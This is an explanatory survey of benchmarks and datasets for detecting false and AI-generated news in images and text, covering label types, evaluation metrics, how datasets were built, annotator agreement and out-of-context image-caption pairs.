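# Benchmarks for detecting AI-generated and manipulated news in images and text

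## What does a benchmark for false news in images and text measure?

Fake news detection is the attempt to find false or fabricated news automatically. Early systems worked on text alone or images alone, but much of what circulates combines the two. In *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) reviewed 9,255 claims from published fact-checks and found that about 20% involved an image and nearly 9% involved video or audio. A false or misleading claim conveyed by an image and text together is usually called multimodal misinformation. A detector labels an item as true or false, or as genuine or synthetic.

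Researchers use benchmarks to compare detectors. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more test datasets with a performance metric, which together represent a task. Each item in a news benchmark is an image, a text or an image-text pair, with a label giving the answer that the dataset's creators consider correct. If detectors need training, researchers train them on some of the items and keep the rest for testing. The detector then labels the test items, and the metric expresses as a number how closely its labels match the creators' labels.

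A high score means that a detector agrees with the benchmark's labels. It shows that the detector can tell false news from true only if the labels record whether the news is false, and labels in this field record several different things.

### Three questions under one name

A veracity label records whether the claim is true. An origin label records whether an AI model made or altered the image or the text, regardless of whether the story is true. A benchmark can also test whether the image belongs with the text. If someone has joined a genuine image to a text about a different event, place, time or person, the result is an out-of-context pair.

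Akhtar and colleagues divide the task in nearly the same way, into veracity, manipulation and out-of-context classification. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) uses their division. Their "manipulation" category is broader than AI origin because it includes edits people make by hand. Akhtar and colleagues also avoid the term "fake news" because people use it ambiguously.

An invented event shows how the answers come apart. Suppose that one night in May a river floods the market square of a town called Averley, and nobody is hurt. Four posts about it appear online:

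| Post | Is the claim true? | Did AI make or alter the content? | Does the image belong to the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true report of the flood, with an AI illustration of the flooded square | True | Yes, the image | Yes in subject, though it is no record of the event |
| A false report that a dam burst and killed forty people, with a genuine photograph of a flood abroad ten years earlier | False | No | No: an out-of-context pair |
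| The same false dam report, with a generated picture of a broken dam | False | Yes, the image | Yes: it shows what the text claims |
| A true report of the flood, with a genuine photograph of the square to which an AI tool has added a looter | False, because of the looter | Yes, one detail of the image | Right event and place, wrong in one detail |

Some of these entries are debatable. The AI illustration is harmless if the caption identifies it as an illustration, but if the caption presents it as a photograph, the post also makes a false claim about the picture. For the altered photograph, dataset creators have to decide whether "true" refers to the sentence or to the whole post. If someone had pasted in the looter by hand, the post would be just as false, but an origin label that covers only AI would mark the picture as genuine.

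*MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by giving each of its 11,000 image-text pairs one of four labels: real, false text, false image, or mismatched pair. The photograph with the looter would count as a false image. In a mismatched pair, the image and text are each correct but mislead in combination, such as a true report of the Averley flood above the old photograph from abroad. The dam report with that same photograph would probably be labelled false text, which would not show that the picture is also out of context.

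An origin label cannot replace a veracity label. Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, in *Fact or Fake?*, distinguish the question deepfake detectors are built to address, "Was this image visually manipulated?", from the one a fact-checker needs answered, "Is the associated claim true?" A flawless detector of AI images would flag three of the four Averley posts: the illustration, the generated dam and the altered photograph. Judged against the veracity labels, it would catch two of the three false posts and wrongly flag the only true one. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, accordingly give each item in their dataset, Weibo26, both kinds of label.

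The mismatch matters because misleading images are often not AI-generated. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) sorted about 66,000 image posts on the platform X to which users had added corrections through its Community Notes system. About 60% had a genuine image in a misleading context, 23% an edited image and 16% an AI-generated one, so even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would have missed most of the posts.

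Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, add a fourth question, about intent, because a writer can arrange accurate statements and genuine pictures so that readers form a false belief. They do not classify an item as false for manipulative intent alone. The truth question can also have more than two answers. In the fact-checking task that *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* studies, a system may find that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient.

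### How a system reaches a verdict

A conventional detector has two parts. Encoders, neural networks already trained on large collections of pictures or text, turn the image and the text into vectors: lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent their content. A classifier turns the vectors into a verdict. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, tested a plain version of this design on three datasets. They left the encoders unchanged, joined the two vectors end to end into one long vector *z*, and trained only the classifier. One classifier they used was logistic regression, which computes

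*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*z* + *b*))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the item is false. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is high for training items labelled false and low for the others. The detector flags a new item if *p* exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Sharma and Patil also tried judging image and text separately and then combining the results, which did slightly worse on average.

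The classifier judges a new item by the patterns that went with the label "false" in its training data, without looking anything up. Its mistakes can look odd to a human reader. Shen and colleagues give two examples from their own detector, which is more elaborate but also judges from the image and text alone. The detector labelled as true a false story about a ceramics museum that came with a matching generated image, and it labelled as fake a true report about thefts of public taps in Japan.

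A vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, can classify news without being trained for the task. The researcher gives it the image, the text and an instruction that lists the permitted answers. The model replies in sentences, which the researcher then has to convert into a label. Liu and colleagues used a program that searches the reply for key phrases, and they counted a reply with no valid answer as wrong. So the score partly reflects whether a model follows instructions. Otter, a small model in their test, reached 4% accuracy on the four labels, where blind guessing gives 25%, which suggests unusable replies more than bad judgement about news.

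The instruction given to a model also affects its accuracy. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, check the text, the image and their consistency in separate steps, and let it look up facts in Wikipedia. Its accuracy on the test set rose from 54% to 61%. Besides such step-by-step systems, Ai and colleagues describe two other approaches, in which researchers either leave the model's parameters unchanged or train it further on labelled news. A benchmark score for "a vision-language model" can come from any of these approaches, so it means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

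### From verdicts to scores

A test set might contain 1,000 images, of which 100 are fabricated and 900 genuine. One detector flags 78 images, 60 of them fabricated and 18 genuine. A useless detector, for comparison, never flags anything.

| Measure | Calculation for the first detector | First detector | Detector that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of fabricated images that it flags | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0% |
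| False-positive rate: share of genuine images that it wrongly flags | 18 of 900 | 2% | 0% |
| Precision: share of flagged images that really are fabricated | 60 of 78 | 77% | undefined |
| Accuracy: share of all images that it labels correctly | 60 + 882 of 1,000 | 94% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the accuracies on the two classes | (60% + 98%) / 2 | 79% | 50% |

When nine images in ten are genuine, a detector that calls every image genuine is 90% accurate, so accuracy barely distinguishes it from one that can identify fabricated images. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, so a detector that gives every image the same label scores 50% whatever the proportion of genuine images. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on that proportion either, because each is calculated from only one class. Precision does depend on it, and falls as fabricated images become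 rarer.

Accuracy can also mislead when most of the pairs are false. In MMFakeBench seven pairs in ten are false, so a detector that flagged every pair would reach 70% accuracy. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) lists scores on this benchmark for vision-language models that answer in a single pass without tools. When the models only have to choose between real and false, GPT-4o reaches 74% accuracy, GPT-5.5 81% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87%. If the test kept the benchmark's mix, GPT-4o is only four points above a detector that flags every pair. When the models also have to name the kind of falsehood, GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 72% accuracy against 70%.

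Many papers report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum. For the detector in the example, F1 is 67%, or 0.67. F1 does not count genuine items that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. The prefix "macro" on any of these measures means that researchers computed the measure separately for each class and then averaged the results.

F1 scores also show the effect of confusing an image's origin with the truth of a claim. Sagar and colleagues ran image-only deepfake detectors on MMFakeBench, whose labels concern the image and text together, and obtained F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.53. A system that searched for evidence about the claim reached about 0.81. Adding the deepfake detectors' output to such a system lowered its F1 by 0.04 to 0.08 on the two benchmarks in the study.

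All the measures so far depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, a detector catches more fabricated items but raises more false alarms. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains that it is calculated by finding the recall and the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, plotting one against the other, and taking the area under the curve. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake item above a random genuine one. For example, if two fabricated images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the fabricated image scores higher in five of the six fake-genuine pairs. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

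The choice of main measure depends on which mistake is more harmful. Sharma and Patil chose macro-precision because, they argue, wrongly casting doubt on credible content can do harm. Someone screening posts for human fact-checkers might prefer recall and accept more false alarms.

### In-domain and transfer tests

The choice of test items matters at least as much as the metric. An in-domain test uses items held out from the dataset the detector was trained on. Sharma and Patil, for example, trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20%. A transfer test uses items from a different dataset, period, platform or generator (an AI model that produces images or text).

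An in-domain test guards against memorisation because the detector was not trained on the exact test items. But those items share sources, topics and production methods with the training items, and a detector can use any of these similarities to score better. Researchers can make the test somewhat stricter by putting all items about one event in the same part of the dataset, as Shen and colleagues did when they divided a dataset themselves, so that no event appears in both training and test.

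Detectors can be much less accurate on a dataset they were not trained on. Sharma and Patil tested detectors on MiRAGeNews, a dataset of genuine and AI-generated news. Those trained on the MiRAGeNews training set averaged 88% accuracy, while detectors of the same design trained on VLDBench, another news dataset, averaged 51%, with an AUROC of 53%.

The two measures disagreed in another pairing. After training on MiRAGeNews, the detectors had an average AUROC of 69% on MMFakeBench, so they still ranked false items above real ones more often than not. Their accuracy was 55%, well below the 70% that comes from flagging every item as false. The detectors could still partly rank items in the new data, but the threshold set on the old data no longer separated false items from real ones well.

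The distinction is harder to apply to a vision-language model that has not been trained on the benchmark. The benchmark is new to the model in that sense, but the model's general training data may have included the test posts or the fact-checks that debunked them, in which case a correct answer may come from memory.

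## Which datasets collect real posts and claims, and who decides that they are false?

Before a real post can be labeled, somebody has to find out what happened, and the researchers who build datasets seldom do this themselves. Most use verdicts from professional fact-checkers, from the platform or website that carried the item, or from users who posted a correction. In some recent datasets, a language model proposes the label and people review it.

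### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations publish an article about each claim they investigate, with the evidence and a rating such as "false" or "miscaptioned". Many also embed hidden, machine-readable fields in the page, using a standard called ClaimReview. Separate fields hold the claim, the person who made it, the organisation that checked it, the date and the rating, so a program can collect thousands of verdicts without interpreting the articles. Each organisation chooses how to express its rating, which may be a number on its own scale, a phrase, or both. For the dam report with the old flood photograph, one organisation might write "false", another "miscaptioned" and a third "missing context", so whoever builds the dataset has to decide whether to treat these as one label or three.

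*MMM-Fact* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) collects 125,449 English items from the fact-checking sites FactCheck.org, PolitiFact, Snopes and Poynter and from the financial news site Nasdaq. It reduces every rating to true, false or "not enough information". Ratings that matched none of its rules went into the last group, which therefore mixes claims that a fact-checker could not settle with claims whose rating the rules failed to recognise. Nasdaq is an odd choice because it is a news outlet, yet it and FactCheck.org supply most of the records. The pictures come from the collected articles, not the original posts, so some may be the publisher's own illustrations. The dataset is probably less useful for research on false news in images and text than its size suggests.

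An early and much smaller collection is the Twitter corpus of the 2016 MediaEval competition, often called VMU-Twitter after the task, Verifying Multimedia Use. Its creators checked images against online reports and collected tweets that shared them. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) notes that the training set has 16,440 tweets but only 410 images, and the test set has 1,090 tweets and 104 images. Each training image appears in about 40 tweets on average, so a detector has far fewer separate cases to learn from than the number of tweets implies.

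MuMiN, which Nielsen and McConville released in 2022, links about 13,000 fact-checked claims to 21 million tweets. A program matched tweets to claims by comparing their meanings, so a tweet's label depends on that match as well as on the fact-checker's verdict. Papadopoulos and colleagues class the dataset as weakly annotated and doubt that its 6,573 images are enough to train a detector.

Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) built *M4FC* from fact-checking articles by 22 organisations in 17 countries. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extract the claim, the verdict and details such as the date and place of the image from each article. The verdicts are labelled true, false, mixture or unverified. The researchers left the last two groups, which together contain only 27 items, out of the true-or-false task. They divided the false claims further into out-of-context images, manipulated or fake images,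 and AI-generated images, so M4FC records something about the image's origin as well as the claim's truth. When they checked the whole test set against the articles by hand, they found errors in only 0.7% of the extracted labels, though copying a verdict from an article is much easier than reaching one.

AVerImaTeC contains 1,297 English image-text claims from fact-checks, each with evidence from the web. It excludes evidence that fact-checkers wrote or that appeared after the claim, so that systems can't simply look up the verdict. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on such claims in which a correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also found good enough evidence.

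### What fact-checkers leave out

A fact-checker's verdict is usually the best one available for a single item, but fact-checking organisations choose claims that look false and seem worth an article, and they seldom write about claims that turn out to be true. Geng and colleagues report that most of the true claims in M4FC are in English or Portuguese, while the Arabic claims are all false, because many organisations outside the English-speaking world never publish an article about a true claim. A detector trained on all ten languages could learn to label Arabic posts as false, and the researchers advise against using the multilingual data for training.

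Factly in India, Fatabyyano in Jordan and PesaCheck in Kenya together supplied 45% of the articles in M4FC. This is a welcome change from datasets built on Snopes, but a score on M4FC still depends heavily on which claims these three newsrooms chose to check.

Dataset creators have to find true items elsewhere to compare with the false ones, and many use captioned photographs from reputable news outlets. COSMOS, a test set of image-caption pairs, combines such photographs with false claims from Snopes. News photographs tend to differ from social media pictures in content and resolution, and their captions are written in a distinct style, so a detector may separate the two sources by these differences rather than by whether the claims are true.

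Geng and colleagues tried another solution. They had GPT-4o write true captions for genuine photographs that had circulated with false ones, giving it the real date, place, people and event. These captions average 109 characters, against 77 for the real claims, and contain more names. A detector trained on them could simply learn that long captions are true, so the researchers recommend them for testing only. The F1 scores of two models that had not trained on M4FC differed by at most 3 points with and without the synthetic captions, which supports that use.

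### The platform, the website or the forum

Collecting posts by source avoids the shortage of true items and takes little work. Fakeddit, which Nakamura and colleagues compiled from the discussion site Reddit, has more than a million posts, 680,798 of which have both an image and text. Each post gets its label from its subreddit, the themed forum where a user published it, so everything from a forum for satirical headlines counts as satire. A label that an item inherits from its source, without anyone checking the item, is called a weak label.

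Fakeddit's coarsest version divides the image-text posts into 413,197 misleading and 267,601 truthful ones. Its finest has six classes: true, satire, misleading content, manipulated content, false connection and impostor content. Neither asks whether a user meant the post to be believed. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked through 300 random items to see what they contained:

| What the 300 items contained | Approximate share |
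|---|---|
| Manipulated images, with a text that adds little | 41% |
| False claims with a loosely related image | 4% |
| Image and text that mislead together | 14% |
| Mostly memes, visual jokes, objects that look like faces, and similar material | 40% |

They describe these figures as a rough estimate, because they made the judgements themselves, without professional fact-checkers. With a sample of 300, the 40% could be off by five or six points in either direction by chance. The larger uncertainty is probably where to draw the line between a joke and a deception. Even so, many Fakeddit posts would not interest a fact-checker, and a detector can do well on the dataset partly by recognising humour. NewsBag has the same weakness more strongly, because its false items come from The Onion and The Poke, which publish satire, and its true ones from the Wall Street Journal and a site called Real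 News.

Source labels can also be wrong in the other direction. A respected newspaper sometimes publishes a false story, which the dataset then labels as true. A few such errors hardly affect training on hundreds of thousands of items, but they matter more in a test set, where a detector that correctly flags the story is marked wrong.

Two Chinese datasets take their false posts from decisions made by the microblogging platform Weibo and their true posts from other sources. Weibo17, which Jin and colleagues published in 2017, has 9,528 posts. Its false posts come from Weibo's debunking service, where a committee examines posts that users report as suspicious. Its true posts come from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The label "true" therefore means little more than that Xinhua published the post, and "false" that a user reported it and the platform agreed. Weibo21, from 2021, has 9,128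 posts sorted into nine subject areas. It also relies on the platform for false posts but takes its true ones from a service that verifies individual stories, which removes the most obvious difference in style between true and false posts.

GossipCop is part of FakeNewsNet, a collection that Shu and colleagues released in 2018. It is named after a website that checked celebrity gossip and scored each story from 0 to 10. The researchers labelled stories that scored below 5 as fake. Because the site mostly wrote about fake stories, they added articles from the entertainment outlet E! Online, all of which they assumed were real. A detector trained on GossipCop learns about celebrity gossip and possibly E! Online's house style, neither of which has an obvious use in detecting fake news about a flood or an election.

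### Users who add corrections

Through Community Notes, registered contributors on X can attach a note to a post they consider misleading. Other contributors rate the note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes the notes and ratings. *The Synthetic Media Shift* drew on Community Notes to compare genuine, edited and AI-generated images.

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) assembled 26,979 posts with images and notes, in seven languages, for *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*. They began with CommunityNotes, a dataset of more than 100,000 posts with notes (Xing and colleagues, 2026), and added posts from X's own release. Contributors write notes on claims that a fact-checking organisation would probably ignore. One note corrects a claim that the Washington Wizards basketball team had not won a playoff series since 1979, and another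 rejects a forecast of an earthquake in Los Angeles within 70 hours.

The researchers removed notes that other contributors had rated unhelpful. This is a weaker filter than keeping only notes rated helpful, since a note can remain undecided when too few people rate it or the raters disagree. An undecided note may reflect only one contributor's opinion. Contributors may also write notes about problems other than falsehood, such as advertisements, scams or stolen content, and Borenstein and colleagues used a vision-language model to separate these posts from misinformation.

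Their collection has no true posts, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms unless someone adds them. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) include true posts in *XFacta*. Their 1,200 false posts from X come from Community Notes and from journalists they describe as BBC-certified. The team reviewed every entry and kept only false posts with clear evidence against them. The 1,200 real posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC, and are labelled true because of their source.

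To limit the effect of this difference, Xiao and colleagues gathered about five times as many real posts as they needed, then chose ones that matched the false posts in topic and whose images, as a group, resembled those of the false posts. The matching removes some easy clues, but a CNN post still reads differently from one by an anonymous account. Labels on the false posts record whether the correction mentioned a generated or manipulated image, a problem with the image's context, or a problem with the text. One post can have several labels, and an absent label means only that the correction did not mention that problem.

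### A language model, with people checking

*VLDBench Evaluating Multimodal Disinformation with Regulatory Alignment* (2025) collects 31,339 articles, each with its lead image, from 58 mainstream news sources including AP News, Reuters and the Guardian, without assuming that they are true. GPT-4o classified each article as "likely" or "unlikely" disinformation three times from the text alone and three times from the text and image together. The majority answer in each set became the proposed label, giving 62,678 labelled instances. A team of 22 reviewers then examined the labels and the model's reasons.

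By the paper's definition, an item is likely disinformation only if it contains a verifiably false claim or a manipulated element and uses that same claim or element to persuade. Surprisingly, 57.1% of the labels are "likely". If they were right, more than half of these articles from AP, Reuters and similar outlets would contain a falsehood meant to persuade. All five records in the paper's printed sample are labeled "likely", including a Guardian article on how to watch a CNN interview with Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, which makes the labels harder to believe.

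The human review may not have been thorough enough to correct such labels. The creators say it took more than 500 hours. If that is the total for all reviewers, they averaged about 29 seconds per instance, or just under a minute per article. The articles average 1,169 words, which most people need four or five minutes to read. The reviewers also saw GPT-4o's answer before giving their own, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion.

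To check how much GPT-4o had influenced the VLDBench labels, two experts labelled 200 items without its help. Their labels agreed with the main ones in 92% of cases, so the influence was probably small, at least on those 200. But the experts followed the same guidelines as everyone else, which tell reviewers to look for factual inaccuracies, logical fallacies and an intention to mislead. If the guidelines lead people to flag ordinary political coverage, two independent readers can agree and both be wrong about whether a claim is false. A VLDBench label looks more like a judgement of how slanted an article seems than a fact-checker's verdict on whether it is true. The VLDBench comparison of models sensibly leaves out GPT-4o, because it would have been marked against its own answers.

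### How closely do annotators agree?

Researchers commonly report agreement between annotators as kappa, written κ, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The common version, Cohen's κ, estimates *p*ₑ from how often each annotator uses each label. Geng and colleagues used Randolph's version, which treats all labels as equally likely. Their annotators had two options, "correct label" and "wrong label", so *p*ₑ is 0.5. For the verdict, both annotators chose "correct" in 89.6% of cases and both chose "wrong" in 0.7%. They agreed in 90.3% of cases, so κ is (0.903 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.81.

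| Dataset | What the annotators judged | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4FC | Whether GPT-4o had copied the fact-checker's verdict correctly | 90% | 0.81 |
| AVerImaTeC | The verdict on the claim | not given | 0.74 |
| VLDBench, main review | GPT-4o's label and reasons | not given | 0.78 |
| VLDBench, 200-item audit | Likely or unlikely disinformation, without the model's help | 92% | 0.82 |
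| Community Notes posts of Borenstein and colleagues | How the image misleads, in broad categories | 65% | not given |
| The same posts, a later check | Whether a model's answer to that question was right | 80% | 0.44 |

These agreement figures can't be used to rank the datasets, because the annotators had different tasks. M4FC has one of the highest values, but its annotators had the easiest task, which was to find a verdict in an article that states it. They agreed less on other details from the same articles, with a κ of only 0.32 for the claimed date of the picture. Geng and colleagues excluded 33 of their 79 annotators for failing attention checks, and the team's later corrections suggest that the remaining annotators often rejected correct labels.

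The last row of the table shows how much κ depends on the mix of answers. Borenstein and colleagues agreed on 80% of the items, but most of the model's answers were right, so two people who mostly ticked "right" would often have agreed by chance. Randolph's formula would give about 0.61 for the same 80%. The 65% in the row above is how often two of the researchers who had developed the categories agreed on why a post misleads, which is harder to settle than whether it does.

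An appendix in one version of the VLDBench paper mentions typical κ values of 0.2 to 0.4 for agreement among annotators, but doesn't explain how these relate to the 0.78 in the main text. The benchmark's labels may therefore be less reliable than the 0.78 suggests.

### Lost posts and ageing datasets

Even a well-labelled dataset is of limited use if other researchers cannot obtain the same items. Social media posts belong to their authors and to the platform, and they may show private people or graphic violence. MuMiN and GossipCop therefore distribute tweet identifiers, and users must download the tweets from the platform. Geng and colleagues provide web addresses for their images and for archived copies, and promise to remove an item if someone shown in it asks. They left out videos partly because fact-check articles usually preserve only a screenshot and the platform has often deleted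 the original.

X's public release of Community Notes does not include the posts that the notes are about or indicate which of them had images. Borenstein and colleagues sampled 25,000 entries and tried to recover the posts by scraping. They kept only the posts with images and merged them into the larger set, which grew by 2,383 posts.

Some posts are also more likely to disappear than others. A user who has been corrected has a reason to delete the post, and platforms remove some of the worst material. Two teams that download the same dataset three years apart may therefore test on different items, and the later team may be missing some of the most blatant cases.

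| Dataset | Size | Period | Language | Labels | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMU-Twitter | 17,530 tweets, 514 images | Published 2016 | Mostly English | Real, fake | Public |
| MuMiN | 13,000 claims, 6,573 images | Published 2022 | 41 languages | Factual, misinformation | Tweet identifiers |
| M4FC | 6,980 claims, 4,982 images | To September 2024 | 10 languages | True, false, with type of falsehood | Image addresses, CC BY-SA licence |
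| AVerImaTeC | 1,297 claims | Published 2025 | English | Verdict, with evidence | Public, apart from a hidden test set |
| MMM-Fact | 125,449 claims | 1995–2025 | English | True, false, not enough information | Public, with full articles |
| Weibo17 | 9,528 posts | 2012–2016 | Chinese | Real, fake | Public |
| Weibo21 | 9,128 posts | 2014–2021 | Chinese | Real, fake, with subject area | On application |
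| GossipCop | About 22,000 articles | Published 2018 | English | Real, fake | Article addresses and tweet identifiers |
| Fakeddit | 680,798 posts with image and text | 2008–2019 | English | Two, three or six classes | Public |
| Posts of Borenstein and colleagues | 26,979 posts | January 2021 – January 2026 | 7 languages | Misleading only, with type | X publishes the notes but not the posts |
| XFacta | 2,400 posts | January 2024 – April 2025 | English | Real, fake, with type of falsehood | Public |
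| VLDBench | 31,339 articles | May 2023 – September 2024 | English | Likely or unlikely disinformation | Public, non-commercial licence |

For other collections, MUSMA's *Multimedia Fact Checking Datasets*, an online catalogue, compares the licences, availability and annotation methods of more than 39 datasets.

Several of the newer datasets were in use in 2026. Six teams entered the final round of the AVerImaTeC competition that Cao and colleagues report, Sharma and Patil trained detectors on VLDBench, and Borenstein and colleagues built on CommunityNotes. VMU-Twitter, Weibo17 and Fakeddit contain events that may well be in the training data of general-purpose models, along with the debunkings. Xiao and colleagues therefore started collecting XFacta in January 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Newer models have later cutoffs, so their training data may include the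 events in XFacta too. XFacta is designed to be updated using a detector that flags new posts for people to verify and add, and VeriTaS, a benchmark from 2026, adds recent claims continuously.

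## How are genuine photographs paired with false captions to make test data?

The photograph in an out-of-context pair is genuine, so a detector of edited or AI-generated images has nothing to find. The text can be true too, as when an accurate report of the Averley flood appears with an old photograph of a flood abroad. Researchers treat out-of-context pairs as a separate task because the pairing may be the only thing that is false.

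Fact-checkers document genuine photographs with false captions too slowly to supply the tens of thousands of examples that researchers want for training. Most training data therefore comes from captioned news photographs, which a program swaps so that the captions no longer match. Nobody needs to check the false pairs to label them, because the dataset's creators know which photographs were swapped.

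### How NewsCLIPpings chooses the wrong photograph

Earlier datasets paired captions with random photographs or changed the names in the text. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, found that both methods make the task too easy. They tested random photographs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns matching images and texts into similar vectors. Given a news caption, the true photograph and four random ones, CLIP picked the true one 97% of the time.

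Swapping names in an article leaves traces in the text that a model can detect without the image. In TamperedNews, a dataset with swapped names, one task is to decide which of two articles belongs to an image. A model given only the names was right 90% of the time in one version of the task and 96% in another. The original system, which also used the image, had reached 93% and 76%.

Luo and colleagues therefore left the captions alone and looked for photographs that were wrong but plausible. They started with VisualNews, a collection of captioned photographs from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. They kept 509,730 pairs with captions of 5 to 30 words and at least two named entities, such as people, places or organisations. A program then searched for a wrong photograph in four ways:

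| Method | Photograph that the program prefers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | The one whose CLIP vector is closest to that of the caption | For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant: flooding in New York |
| Text-text similarity | The one whose own caption is closest to the given caption | For the same caption: the president of a Japanese company |
| Same person | One of the same person, with a caption that is otherwise as different as possible | For a caption about Angela Merkel: Merkel at a summit |
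| Same kind of scene | The one whose setting looks most similar | For the Fukushima caption: a highway in Chile destroyed by an earthquake |

The Fukushima caption, "Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami in March", names no person, so the same-person method does not apply. The program looks for a similar scene instead. It first discards photographs dated less than 30 days from the original and those whose captions share a named entity with the Fukushima caption, because they might fit that caption. It then ranks the rest by how much their setting resembles the original photograph's, and the Chilean highway ranks near the top.

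Next, CLIP scores how well each photograph fits the caption. Suppose the original photograph scores 0.27 and the highway photograph scores 0.29. The program selects the highway photograph because candidates that score at least as high as the original take priority. If no candidate reached 0.27, the program would still select the highest-ranked one, but that pair might be removed in the last step. In that step, Luo and colleagues removed the pairs in which the wrong photograph scored furthest below the original, until the wrong photograph scored at least as high in half of the remaining pairs. As a result, picking the photograph with the higher CLIP score is no more accurate than guessing.

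The same caption then appears in two items, once with the photo of the plant, labelled genuine, and once with the photo of the highway, labelled false. Because every caption is used once each way, a detector that reads only the text can't get more than 50% right. The full dataset has about 988,000 different pairs. Most researchers use a smaller version of 85,360 pairs, drawn equally from the four methods and split into 71,072 for training, 7,024 for validation and 7,264 for testing.

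People find it hard to recognise false pairs. Luo and colleagues showed crowdworkers 200 pairs, half of them false, and told them not to use a search engine. Five workers judged each pair. They recognised 96% of the genuine pairs but only 35% of the false ones, and all five were wrong about 31 of the 100 false pairs. The researchers estimated that someone with more knowledge could have recognised about two thirds of those 31, which leaves about ten that may be impossible to recognise from the pair alone. Genuine news captions also sometimes match their photographs only loosely. For example, a caption may name two politicians when the photograph shows one.

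The false pairs also have no deceptive purpose. In one, a caption about a Ford C-Max accompanies a picture of a Honda minivan, a mismatch of little interest to a fact-checker. More importantly, each caption is true of some other photograph, whereas the text in a real hoax is often false.

### Pairs made in other ways

Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021) set a different task in *COSMOS*, where a detector receives a photograph and two captions from different sources and must decide whether the captions link the photograph to different events. They trained the model on about 200,000 news photographs without labels for misuse. For each photograph, the model received the real caption and a random one, and learned to give the real one a higher score. Because the model scores each object in the photograph separately, it also learns which object a caption is about.

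Under a fixed rule, the photograph then counts as out of context if both captions refer to largely the same part of it but differ in meaning by more than a set amount. Random captions are enough for this kind of training because the model only has to learn which words go with which objects. The test set is more realistic, with 1,700 photographs from Snopes and news sites that the researchers labelled by hand. Half of them are out of context. The detector reached 85% accuracy.

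This design works only if someone has already found a second caption, and it doesn't identify which caption is false. Later tests also showed that a model can do well on COSMOS without using the photograph. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali-English benchmark of out-of-context images, reports that text alone is often enough on its data too, and attributes this largely to how the benchmark was constructed.

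Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, started from real-world false captions. Their test set, 5Pils-OOC, contains 624 photographs, many from India and Ethiopia, that the fact-checking organisations Factly, PesaCheck and 211Check had investigated. It excludes edited images, fakes and collages. The researchers kept the false caption for each photograph and had GPT-4 write a true one, which made 1,248 pairs. GPT-4 used whatever the fact-check gave of the photograph's date, place and purpose, and wrote up to 30 words. Differences in style between the true and false captions matter less because 5Pils-OOC is only for testing, as with the synthetic captions in M4FC.

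### From 60% to more than 90%

In 2021, Luo and colleagues' CLIP-based detectors reached between 60% and 67% accuracy on the balanced version of NewsCLIPpings. The weakest detector caught only half of the false pairs. Later systems that use only the image and its caption have reached a little over 80% accuracy.

Larger gains came from searching the web. In 2022, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran two searches for each pair and published the results with the dataset. One search used the photograph to find pages where it had appeared and the captions it had there. The other used the caption to find photographs. A detector can then compare the given caption with the captions from the first search, and the given photograph with the photographs from the second. For the dam report, the first search might return ten-year-old articles about a flood abroad.

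*Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) compares many of these systems and adds two more, MUSE and AITR. In *MAD-Sherlock* (Lakara, Channing and colleagues, 2024), several copies of a vision-language model debate each pair, with summaries of web pages that contain the photograph. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses two large models to train a small one, MMKD, and needs correct labels for less than a tenth of the training pairs.

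| System | Accuracy with the pair alone | Accuracy with web evidence | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP classifiers, 2021 | 60–67% | – | Luo and colleagues |
| CCN, 2022 | – | 85% | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Detector Transformer, 2023 | 77% | – | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| RED-DOT, 2023 | 82% | 90% | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| SNIFFER, 2024 | – | 88% | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
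| MUSE, 2024 | 81% | 90% | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| AITR, 2024 | – | 93% | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Debate between LLaVA models, 2024 | 77% | 86% | Lakara and colleagues |
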